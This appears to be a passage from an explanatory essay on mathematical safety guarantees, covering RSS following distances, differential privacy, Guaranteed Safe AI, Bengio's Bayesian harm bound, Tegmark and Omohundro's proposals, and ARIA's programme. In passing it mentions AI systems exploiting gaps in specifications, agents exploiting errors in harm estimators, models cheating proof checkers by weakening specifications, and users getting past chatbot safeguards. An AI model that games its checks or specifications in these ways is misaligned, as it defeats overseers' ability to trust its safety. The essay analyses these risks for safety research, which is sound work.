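The same proof works for every choice of ρ, a, b and B. The judgement about how safe is safe enough therefore lies in these four numbers. This table shows the effect of changing one at a time in the example, along with the traffic that a lane could carry if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance:

| Change from the original example | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
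|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m | about 1,180 |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m | about 1,760 |
| Response time of half a second instead of one | 40.4 m | about 1,600 |
| Car in front may stop instantly | 81.5 m | about 840 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the last setting because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to choose the values, and they suggest different values for wet or icy roads. Mobileye compares the choice to setting a speed limit, since one country might require longer gaps while another might prefer cars that fit more smoothly into traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

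A mistaken number can make a valid proof useless. Suppose regulators approve the 36.3-metre gap, but the car behind can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road. If the car in front makes an emergency stop, the car behind could hit it at about 12.7 metres a second, or 46 km/h.

### Blame and crashes

RSS also permits some crashes even when every number is reasonable. In the original example, suppose the car in front has unusually good brakes and decelerates at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so the gap of 56.5 metres is 5 metres too short, and the car behind could hit it at about 6.3 m/s. Under RSS the car behind has responded properly and is not responsible, even though its passengers may be hurt.

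Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues openly aim for a guarantee narrower than preventing all harm, which is that a car will never be part of the cause of an accident. They point out that there would be no accidents if every road user obeyed the rules and the assumptions held. As long as people drive too, the guarantee is mainly about fault. That is useful to courts and insurers, and a car that never causes a crash will probably be in fewer crashes, but it could still injure a pedestrian in a crash that someone else caused.

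Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also shaped the rule to make the proof easier. They considered requiring a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, but left this out of this rule. Although the requirement might prevent some collisions, it could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. The software would then have to consider all the surrounding cars together instead of one at a time, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof.

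Other objections concern perception, because the distance formula assumes that the car knows the gap and both speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and rely on at least two independent systems to detect each object, but fog might cause both to fail at once. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, lists later work by other researchers on uncertain perception, swerving to avoid a crash, and fitting the parameters to recorded human driving.

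### RSS in standards

Mobileye hoped that RSS would become a standard. One of its executives, Jack Weast, chaired a group at IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, and Mobileye described the group's aim at the time as a formal model for the decisions of automated vehicles. The standard that IEEE published in 2022, IEEE 2846, is more modest. It lists the assumptions about other road users that any such model must at least consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but does not require RSS or any other model. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, the standard gives examples of how to use the assumptions only in annexes for information, does not cover errors of perception, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. In Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, Weast calls the standard a "minimum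 bar", and the article lists RSS as one of several pieces of research behind it.

IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment that extends the standard to more situations and more kinds of road user, and mentions a 2025 guide to applying the assumptions. The group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, but not Mobileye. IAA Mobility (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, with a common process for approving them and assessing their safety. The industry has thus adopted the idea that designers should state their assumptions about other drivers, but it has not agreed on one formula or set of numbers.

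### How a stand-in fails

The most obvious problem is that the narrower property doesn't cover some harms, such as Mary's higher premiums or a crash caused by someone else. These gaps do little damage if people remember them, but they become dangerous when a company advertises its software as "provably private" or "provably safe" and its customers take the words in their everyday sense.

A narrower guarantee can also shift harm to other people. Doubling the gap between cars may prevent motorway collisions but push traffic onto streets where children play. A regulator who counts only motorway collisions will record an improvement. Coarser census figures reduce the risk to each person who answers, but a tiny county may lose the data that would have brought it a school or a clinic. Late figures can do similar damage. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports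 that after the ban on noise and other upheavals at the Bureau, results from its largest annual survey came out six weeks late in 2026. One researcher there expects federal money to be shared out less fairly because the calculations will use old data.

The hardest failure to foresee arises when someone tries to do well on the stand-in. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that an indicator tends to become less informative once people have a reason to push it in one direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe how this could happen with self-driving cars. Companies cite the miles their cars have driven without an accident and the number of times a human had to take over. Both figures are normally some evidence of safety. But a company that wants good figures can send its cars along empty roads, where the miles add up and nobody has to intervene,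 and learn very little about how the cars behave in heavy traffic.

Software that searches for the best-scoring behaviour can find such loopholes without anyone intending it. Suppose designers train a car to reach its destination as quickly as possible, with the following-distance rule as its only constraint. The rule limits how close the car may get to the one in front, but it does not forbid cutting into a small gap ahead of a lorry and braking hard. RSS has a separate rule against reckless cutting in for this reason, but training will also favour behaviour that only just complies with each added rule. In ordinary driving, keeping a proper distance goes together with many other careful habits that nobody wrote down, and training a system on distance alone does not teach it those habits.

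A proven limit withstands this optimisation pressure better than an indicator does. If the theorem's assumptions hold, taking part cannot raise Ann's expected cost by more than a factor of e^ε, however cleverly an insurer's software uses a published table, because the inequality covers every possible use of the results.

Data publishers can still choose what ε measures. A company might truthfully advertise an ε of 0.1 for each table but publish 100 tables a year, which brings the total to 10 and the factor to about 22,000. The company might also count each purchase or message, instead of each person, as one record. Dwork and Roth give the example of a social network, where a program could protect each friendship but protect a person with hundreds of friends far less. The company's program and the social network's could both pass verification with ε = 0.1 in the specification, so anyone who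 relies on the figure has to ask what it covers and over what period.

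## Proposals to verify an AI system's effects on the world

Differential privacy and RSS each address one kind of risk from software with one task. An AI system that runs a laboratory or advises patients can affect people in many more ways. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general method, Guaranteed Safe AI, for such systems. The group of 17 includes Joseph Halpern, who co-wrote the causal definition of harm, and Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme.

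They first argue that testing is weak, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for mathematical models. But bridge engineers also test their materials, and a low failure rate is weaker than a proof that no bridge will fall.

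### World model, specification and verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system comes with a safety specification, a verifier and a world model. The definition sets a condition for each:

- **Specification:** it encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally set through collective deliberation.
- **Verifier:** it provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the computer does more work.
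- **World model:** it covers every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it errs towards including too many possibilities.

The condition on the world model is the most demanding, and no verifier can check it. The condition on the specification is looser than it looks because deliberation is an ideal rather than a requirement. A company could choose the risk criteria by itself and still claim to meet the definition.

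In the formal version, the policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and the world model m gives the possible results of each action in each situation. The specification assigns a score from 0 to 1 to the pair (π, m), and the verifier calculates or estimates that score. The system qualifies if the score lies in a permissible range.

Suppose an AI system sets the doses on a drug pump, and the score is the probability that the patient gets through the day unharmed. Doctors don't know how fast this patient's body clears the drug. The world model can therefore contain two sets of probabilities, one for fast clearance and one for slow, without specifying which is more likely. If the score is 99.8% for fast clearance and 98.5% for slow, a cautious specification uses the lower figure. People still have to choose where the permissible range starts, and the system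 passes if they choose 98% but fails if they choose 99%.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A model that allowed for slow responses to MCAS, for example, would have exposed the danger in Boeing's assumption about pilots. But a wider range leaves the system with fewer actions it can prove safe, so a car can hardly move if its model of the street lets pedestrians step in front of it at any moment.

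A more detailed model of physics does not solve this problem. The proposal's most ambitious kind of world model is one that a verifier has proved consistent with the basic laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

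### Eight levels of specification

The proposal ranks specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column of this table applies each level to a chatbot that gives medical advice:

| Level | Kind of specification | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company releases the chatbot without one |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuition | Reviewers approve or reject sample answers |
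| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect | "Never give harmful advice" |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Never recommend more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day |
| 4 | Logic that relies on trained networks for some concepts | Advice that a network classes as dangerous must have a probability below 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | Many parts written by AI, all audited by people | AI-written rules for every drug, checked by pharmacists |
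| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A full formal definition of medical harm |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The wishes of patients, doctors and everyone else |

Level 0 cannot meet the definition, which requires a specification. Level 1 doesn't fit it well either, because Dalrymple and colleagues describe a specification as mathematical, and level 1 relies on a reviewer's intuition. They regard level 3 as usable now. Engineers routinely write such specifications for controllers, for example to stop a robot from hitting things or to keep a drone within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues are more tentative about level 6. They think people may be able to write comprehensive specifications by hand and offer the causal definition of harm as a starting point, but they admit that applying it in a complex world model would be very difficult.

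A higher level is safer only if people can get it right. At level 4, a proof depends on how well the network recognises dangerous advice. At level 5, auditors have to notice what the AI system left out, and omissions were the usual fault in the AI-written specifications for software repairs. Level 7 would be a complete specification for everyone. Because people want incompatible things, it would either contradict itself or include a rule for deciding whose wishes count. Arrow's theorem limits what such a rule can do if it uses only people's rankings of the options.

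The proposal also bars specifications from demanding an unlimited amount of anything, such as the most health possible, a restriction that is useful at every level. Each specification must have a point at which the system has fully satisfied it and has no reason to push further. This reduces the pressure that makes indicators fail under Goodhart's law, although the system can still exploit gaps in the specification before reaching that point.

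### Errors in the world model

World models are never perfect, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for this. Suppose the model is wrong at each step with a probability of at most ε, and a verifier has proved that the system stays safe for n steps in the model. The probability that it stays safe in reality is then at least

*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

The chance of getting through one step without a modelling error is at least 1 − ε, and the system has to do so n times. This table gives the result for 1,000 steps and for a system that takes one step a second for a day:

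| Chance of error per step | 1,000 steps | 86,400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | about 92% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.99% |

These figures are minimums, since many modelling errors do no harm. But a model that is right 99.9% of the time guarantees very little over a long run.

The formula also requires the chance of error at each step to stay below ε whatever happened in earlier steps. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, and is set at 1 in 1,000, the errors could be spread so that every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one. The guaranteed chance of a run without errors would then drop from 37% to zero, though it would still be 99.9% if ε were 1 in a million.

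A team would also have to estimate ε. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in a million, they would need to observe about three million independent steps without an error. The proof therefore depends on the kind of testing it was meant to improve on, and the test conditions would have to resemble those in which people use the system. An attacker can make the tests irrelevant by steering the system into the rare situations where the model is wrong.

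Dalrymple and colleagues propose two sensible ways to limit the damage. Operators can approve the system for a short period and require new verification before it continues, which keeps n small. They can also monitor whether observations match the model's predictions and switch to a simple backup controller when they don't. The backup needs its own safety argument, because turning off the controller of a moving car is dangerous.

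### A limit on harm when the right model is unknown

Software can use Bayesian reasoning to consider many world models, weighting each by how well it explains the data, instead of relying on one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to put an upper bound on the probability of harm without knowing which model is true.

Suppose an AI system proposes a new dose for a patient, and three theories remain plausible:

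| Theory | Current weight | Chance that the dose harms the patient |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 5% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is about 1.1%, which would be far too low if C were true. The highest of the three figures, 60%, is safe to use as a limit, but among thousands of theories, a far-fetched one will nearly always predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest figure among the theories that are plausible enough. They rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. With α at 5%, the software keeps A and B but drops C, so the limit is the higher of their two figures, 5%.

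The theorem involves a second number, δ, the probability of failure that people will tolerate. If α is less than δ times the weight that the true theory had before any data came in, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the limit. The proof is short:

1. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's weight. When the true theory generates the data, W does not rise on average from one observation to the next.
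2. A positive quantity that never rises on average has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.
3. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting weight.
4. That is more than α, and the combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, so the software always keeps the true theory.
5. The highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps is therefore at least as high as the true one.

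The limit depends heavily on the true theory's starting weight. If that weight was 1 in 1,000 and people tolerate a 5% failure probability, α must be below 0.00005. The software then keeps theory C, and the limit rises to 60%. The software would reject a probably harmless dose until more data made C much less plausible.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that when observations are independent and all come from the same source, the true theory's weight approaches 100%. After enough data, the software needs to consult only the theory with the highest product of weight and chance of harm. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, so nobody can tell from it when the limit has become reliable.

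Both results assume that the true theory is one of the candidates and starts with a weight above zero. They also assume that the candidates can be listed, even if the list is infinite, and that the software can calculate their weights. The first assumption is the hardest to defend, because scientists rarely have a perfectly true theory of anything as complex as a patient. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weights would settle on the closest available theories. Those theories may still underestimate a particular harm.

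Harm must also be a yes-or-no event. Developers need data that carry information about harm, but they don't have to define it formally. The paper leaves the source of such data to future work. If the data are records of harm, a theory that predicts when harm happens can agree perfectly with one that predicts when someone records it, until the recording fails. With a small enough α, the software keeps both theories. It could then avoid tampering with the records, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

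Software could also treat different interpretations of the word "harm" as competing theories. If it then took the highest figure, any interpretation with enough weight could veto an action. This is cautious, but it has the same drawback as letting each patient at the clinic set a minimum. If one interpretation counts every delay in treatment as harm and another counts every risky treatment, the software might find no action it is allowed to take.

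### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a simple game. A player repeatedly chooses one of ten levers, each with an unknown average reward, and learns about the others from each result. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. There are 1,024 possible theories of the rewards, all equally likely at the start. A guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is too high.

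Over 10,000 games, the results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the player rarely died but earned little. When it was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few levers and explosions were frequent. With values in between, the method performed about as well as using the weighted average. A 95% guarantee in this game requires an α below about 0.00005, at the cautious end. The experiment confirms that the theorem can protect the player, but the player loses a large share of the rewards.

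The risk over a whole game can be much higher than the limit set for each action. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is about 93%. An AI system that takes thousands of actions would need a much stricter limit on each one, and even more theories would be able to block its actions.

A real system could not list every theory, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the weights and the limit with neural networks. They acknowledge that the estimates will contain errors and ask how to stop an AI agent from learning to exploit those errors. If a network underestimates one kind of danger, the agent could favor actions that carry it, and the theorem does not rule this out because it assumes exact weights.

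### The claim that proof is the only path

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that only mathematical proof can guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It proposes that powerful computers run only programs that carry a proof of their own safety. Secure devices would apply similar rules to drones, laboratories and chip factories. Under this plan, if terrorists used AI to design a virus, the design software, the computers, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, which would stop the attack.

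Tegmark and Omohundro base part of their argument on the logician Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may well find it.

If no proof of safety exists, we can infer that a computer is unsafe when the axioms describe its design completely. We can't infer the same about the world, because the axioms may leave out the fact that keeps people safe. In the heart monitor example, nobody can prove that a nurse will hear the buzzer without assuming that one is close by. The missing proof shows that the other assumptions allow a nurse to be absent, but a nurse may always be there. Gödel's completeness theorem also doesn't establish how long a proof is or how to find it.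 The argument is still a good reason to prefer provable designs for computers under attack, because an attacker will search for any gap.

The claim that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible has a similar weakness, because it depends on the proof's assumptions being true. Dalrymple and colleagues, a group that includes Tegmark and Omohundro, mention that people have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware. One such technique reads the same memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change value, which the usual mathematical model of memory doesn't allow.

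Tegmark and Omohundro were more accurate about the progress of AI. In 2023 they thought the two really hard steps were writing programs and proving them correct, and they expected AI to transform both. AI systems have since done both for software such as lean-zip. Much of the difficulty now lies in the specification, the step they wanted to leave to humans, with help from AI.

They also compare their plan with drug regulation, in which a company must "prove" to officials that a new drug is safe. But drug companies rely on statistical evidence from clinical trials on a sample of patients. The comparison shows that society can demand strong evidence before allowing a product, but also that it accepts evidence other than mathematical proof.

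### The dispute over DNA

Critics have concentrated on the DNA synthesis machine. They object that proving its products safe for people would require a model of how any DNA sequence could affect a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell far simpler than a human one. A person has about 36 trillion cells, and some viruses cause harm over years.

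A simulation also needs data about its starting point. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Harm is also hard to specify. DNA can harm people as part of a virus or when someone inserts it into human cells, so a definition of harmful DNA has to cover what people do with it as well as its sequence.

Advocates of proof reply that a narrower property can be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The secure devices that Tegmark and Omohundro describe could also check for a digital signature, so that a machine would make only what some authority had approved. The three specifications require very different proofs:

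| Specification | What the proof must describe | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Never make DNA that harms people | The machine, human biology and how people use DNA | Whether those descriptions are right |
| Never make DNA on a list of known pathogens | The machine and the list | Dangers that are not on the list |
| Make only DNA that an authority has approved | The machine and the signature check | Whether the authority judged correctly |

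The critics are right about the first specification, and advocates have proposed versions of it. Tegmark and Omohundro want design software to produce only what is provably safe for humans. In one worked example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system verifies that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. The other two specifications do avoid nearly all the biology, as the advocates say, and machines that meet them could prevent terrible attacks. But the advocates could prove only that such a machine obeys a list or an authority. Biologists would still have to decide which DNA is dangerous, and they could be wrong.

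Critics sometimes ask for more than a proof needs. A DNA synthesizer can be made safe without simulating a whole body if it follows a cautious rule that rejects any sequence whose effects are unclear. But this rule would also reject much of the new DNA that researchers need to study. A better understanding of biology, perhaps gained with the help of AI, would let the synthesizer accept more of it.

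A guarantee that failures are rare would offer little protection here. If a machine wrongly accepted 1% of dangerous orders at random, an attacker who placed 100 orders would have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. The advocates accept that guarantees against attackers must be very strong, so the narrower specifications suit their purpose better than estimates of biological risk do.

### Designing systems for proof

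Another reply is that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, rather than having to verify existing ones. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly want engineers to use formal methods from the start of a design and to divide a system into parts that they can verify separately.

Designing systems to make proofs easier is a good answer to objections based on Rice's theorem. It is also convincing for locks, chips and networks, which people build. It is less convincing for patients, voters or ecosystems, because engineers cannot redesign them and can only limit how the software affects them.

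Even when people have designed a machine, a proof covers only the design, so a buyer also needs to know that the actual machine matches it and hasn't been altered. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, but they list as an unsolved problem how to prove that the sensors would catch every physical attack. Ammann likewise treats it as an open question how someone who did not produce a proof can be sure that it describes the system in front of them. Inspections would help, but the buyer would then have to trust the inspectors.

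### Every method makes assumptions

The most general reply to the critics is that all safety methods rely on assumptions about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model makes those assumptions explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system is safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by any other method.

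Proofs make their assumptions explicit, which is an important advantage over testing. A company that tests a chatbot on 10,000 questions assumes that its users will ask similar ones, and it may never write this down. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a proof about a large world model may need many more assumptions than a test does.

A vaccine trial can provide good evidence that a vaccine is safe without a detailed model of the body, because it tests the vaccine directly on volunteers. Such evidence is statistical and may not cover rare effects or different patients, but it can still be better than a proof about a poor model.

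Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because the system has to predict only the events that matter to its plan and can correct its mistakes along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. The system's knowledge might also be spread through a neural network in a form nobody can read or check.

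### Hatfield-Dodds on the choice of effort

Hatfield-Dodds accepts formal verification as one safety method among several, and his objections are mainly about how people should spend their time. He would rather they did threat modelling, which means listing the dangers that concern them and asking directly why each would or wouldn't happen.

Improving the world model can reduce risk more than verifying the program when the model is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the chance that a program violates its specification is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the world model leaves out something dangerous is 1 in 10. A perfect proof about the program reduces the combined risk from about 10.1% to 10%. The same effort spent on the model could reduce it much more. Verification can reduce risk more for an operating system kernel, where the environment is well understood and many bugs are possible. Threat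 modelling and verification can also support each other, because someone has to list the dangers before writing a specification.

His objection that neural networks are far too large to verify applies to proofs about the networks themselves. He adds that some proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which makes their conclusions irrelevant to the real machine. Guaranteed Safe AI can avoid both problems because the verifier can check each output without examining how the network produced it. If a network proposes a train timetable, the verifier only has to check the timetable. But the verifier needs a model of the railway to do this, so his criticism of world models still applies.

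Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified tools, but he doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Ordinary software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using AI for them. A tool can also easily become an agent if someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and sends each answer to a robot. Verified hardware could block only the actions that its specification forbids.

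### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally included a team that would develop specialised AI to work with the programme's world models and proofs. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), an interview with David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why ARIA abandoned this part. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he wanted would soon appear without ARIA's help. ARIA stopped selecting a team shortly before applications closed. According to Ammann, it moved the £18 million for this work to software tools for modelling and proof.

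Ammann's second reason for the new direction is that timely international agreement to run powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme had hoped to build that agreement, and now aims to make society more resilient instead. Neither reason implies that the original idea was impossible. But a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems that have to pass through it, so without such an agreement even a perfect gatekeeper would have had a limited effect.

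Cybersecurity now comes first, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is good evidence that this can work. An earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, put verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles, such as a helicopter that carries a crew, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers.

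ARIA also expects AI companies to train their models on its open-source tools. Dalrymple argues that it will be much harder for a model to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But a model that also writes the specification can still cheat by writing one that requires less.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann hopes to extend its methods to energy, transport, medical devices and scientific models. For sciences such as epidemiology and ecology, where the causes are uncertain, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A model of an epidemic can be free of contradictions and still predict far too few deaths.

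ARIA is still trying to specify harm. Ammann wants to support several kinds of specification, including one that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Such a specification makes its baseline explicit but may be too easy to satisfy. Suppose software controls a power grid during a shortage, and every hospital would lose power if the software did nothing. A plan that keeps the power on at six of ten hospitals harms nobody compared with doing nothing, even if another plan would have kept it on at nine. For software that people depend on, the specification would also need to compare the plan with what a competent operator would do.

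The programme also funds research on how the people affected can help set specifications, including ways for them to deliberate about acceptable risks and bargaining methods that work when their preferences are only partly known. Ammann would consider the work successful if specifications came "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That is a better standard than a company's own opinion, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe what millions of people would think after careful discussion. Researchers could ask several separate groups to discuss the same question, such as which hospitals should keep their electricity, and see whether they reach similar answers. If they don't, someone with authority will have to choose an answer before a verifier can check the grid's software against it.
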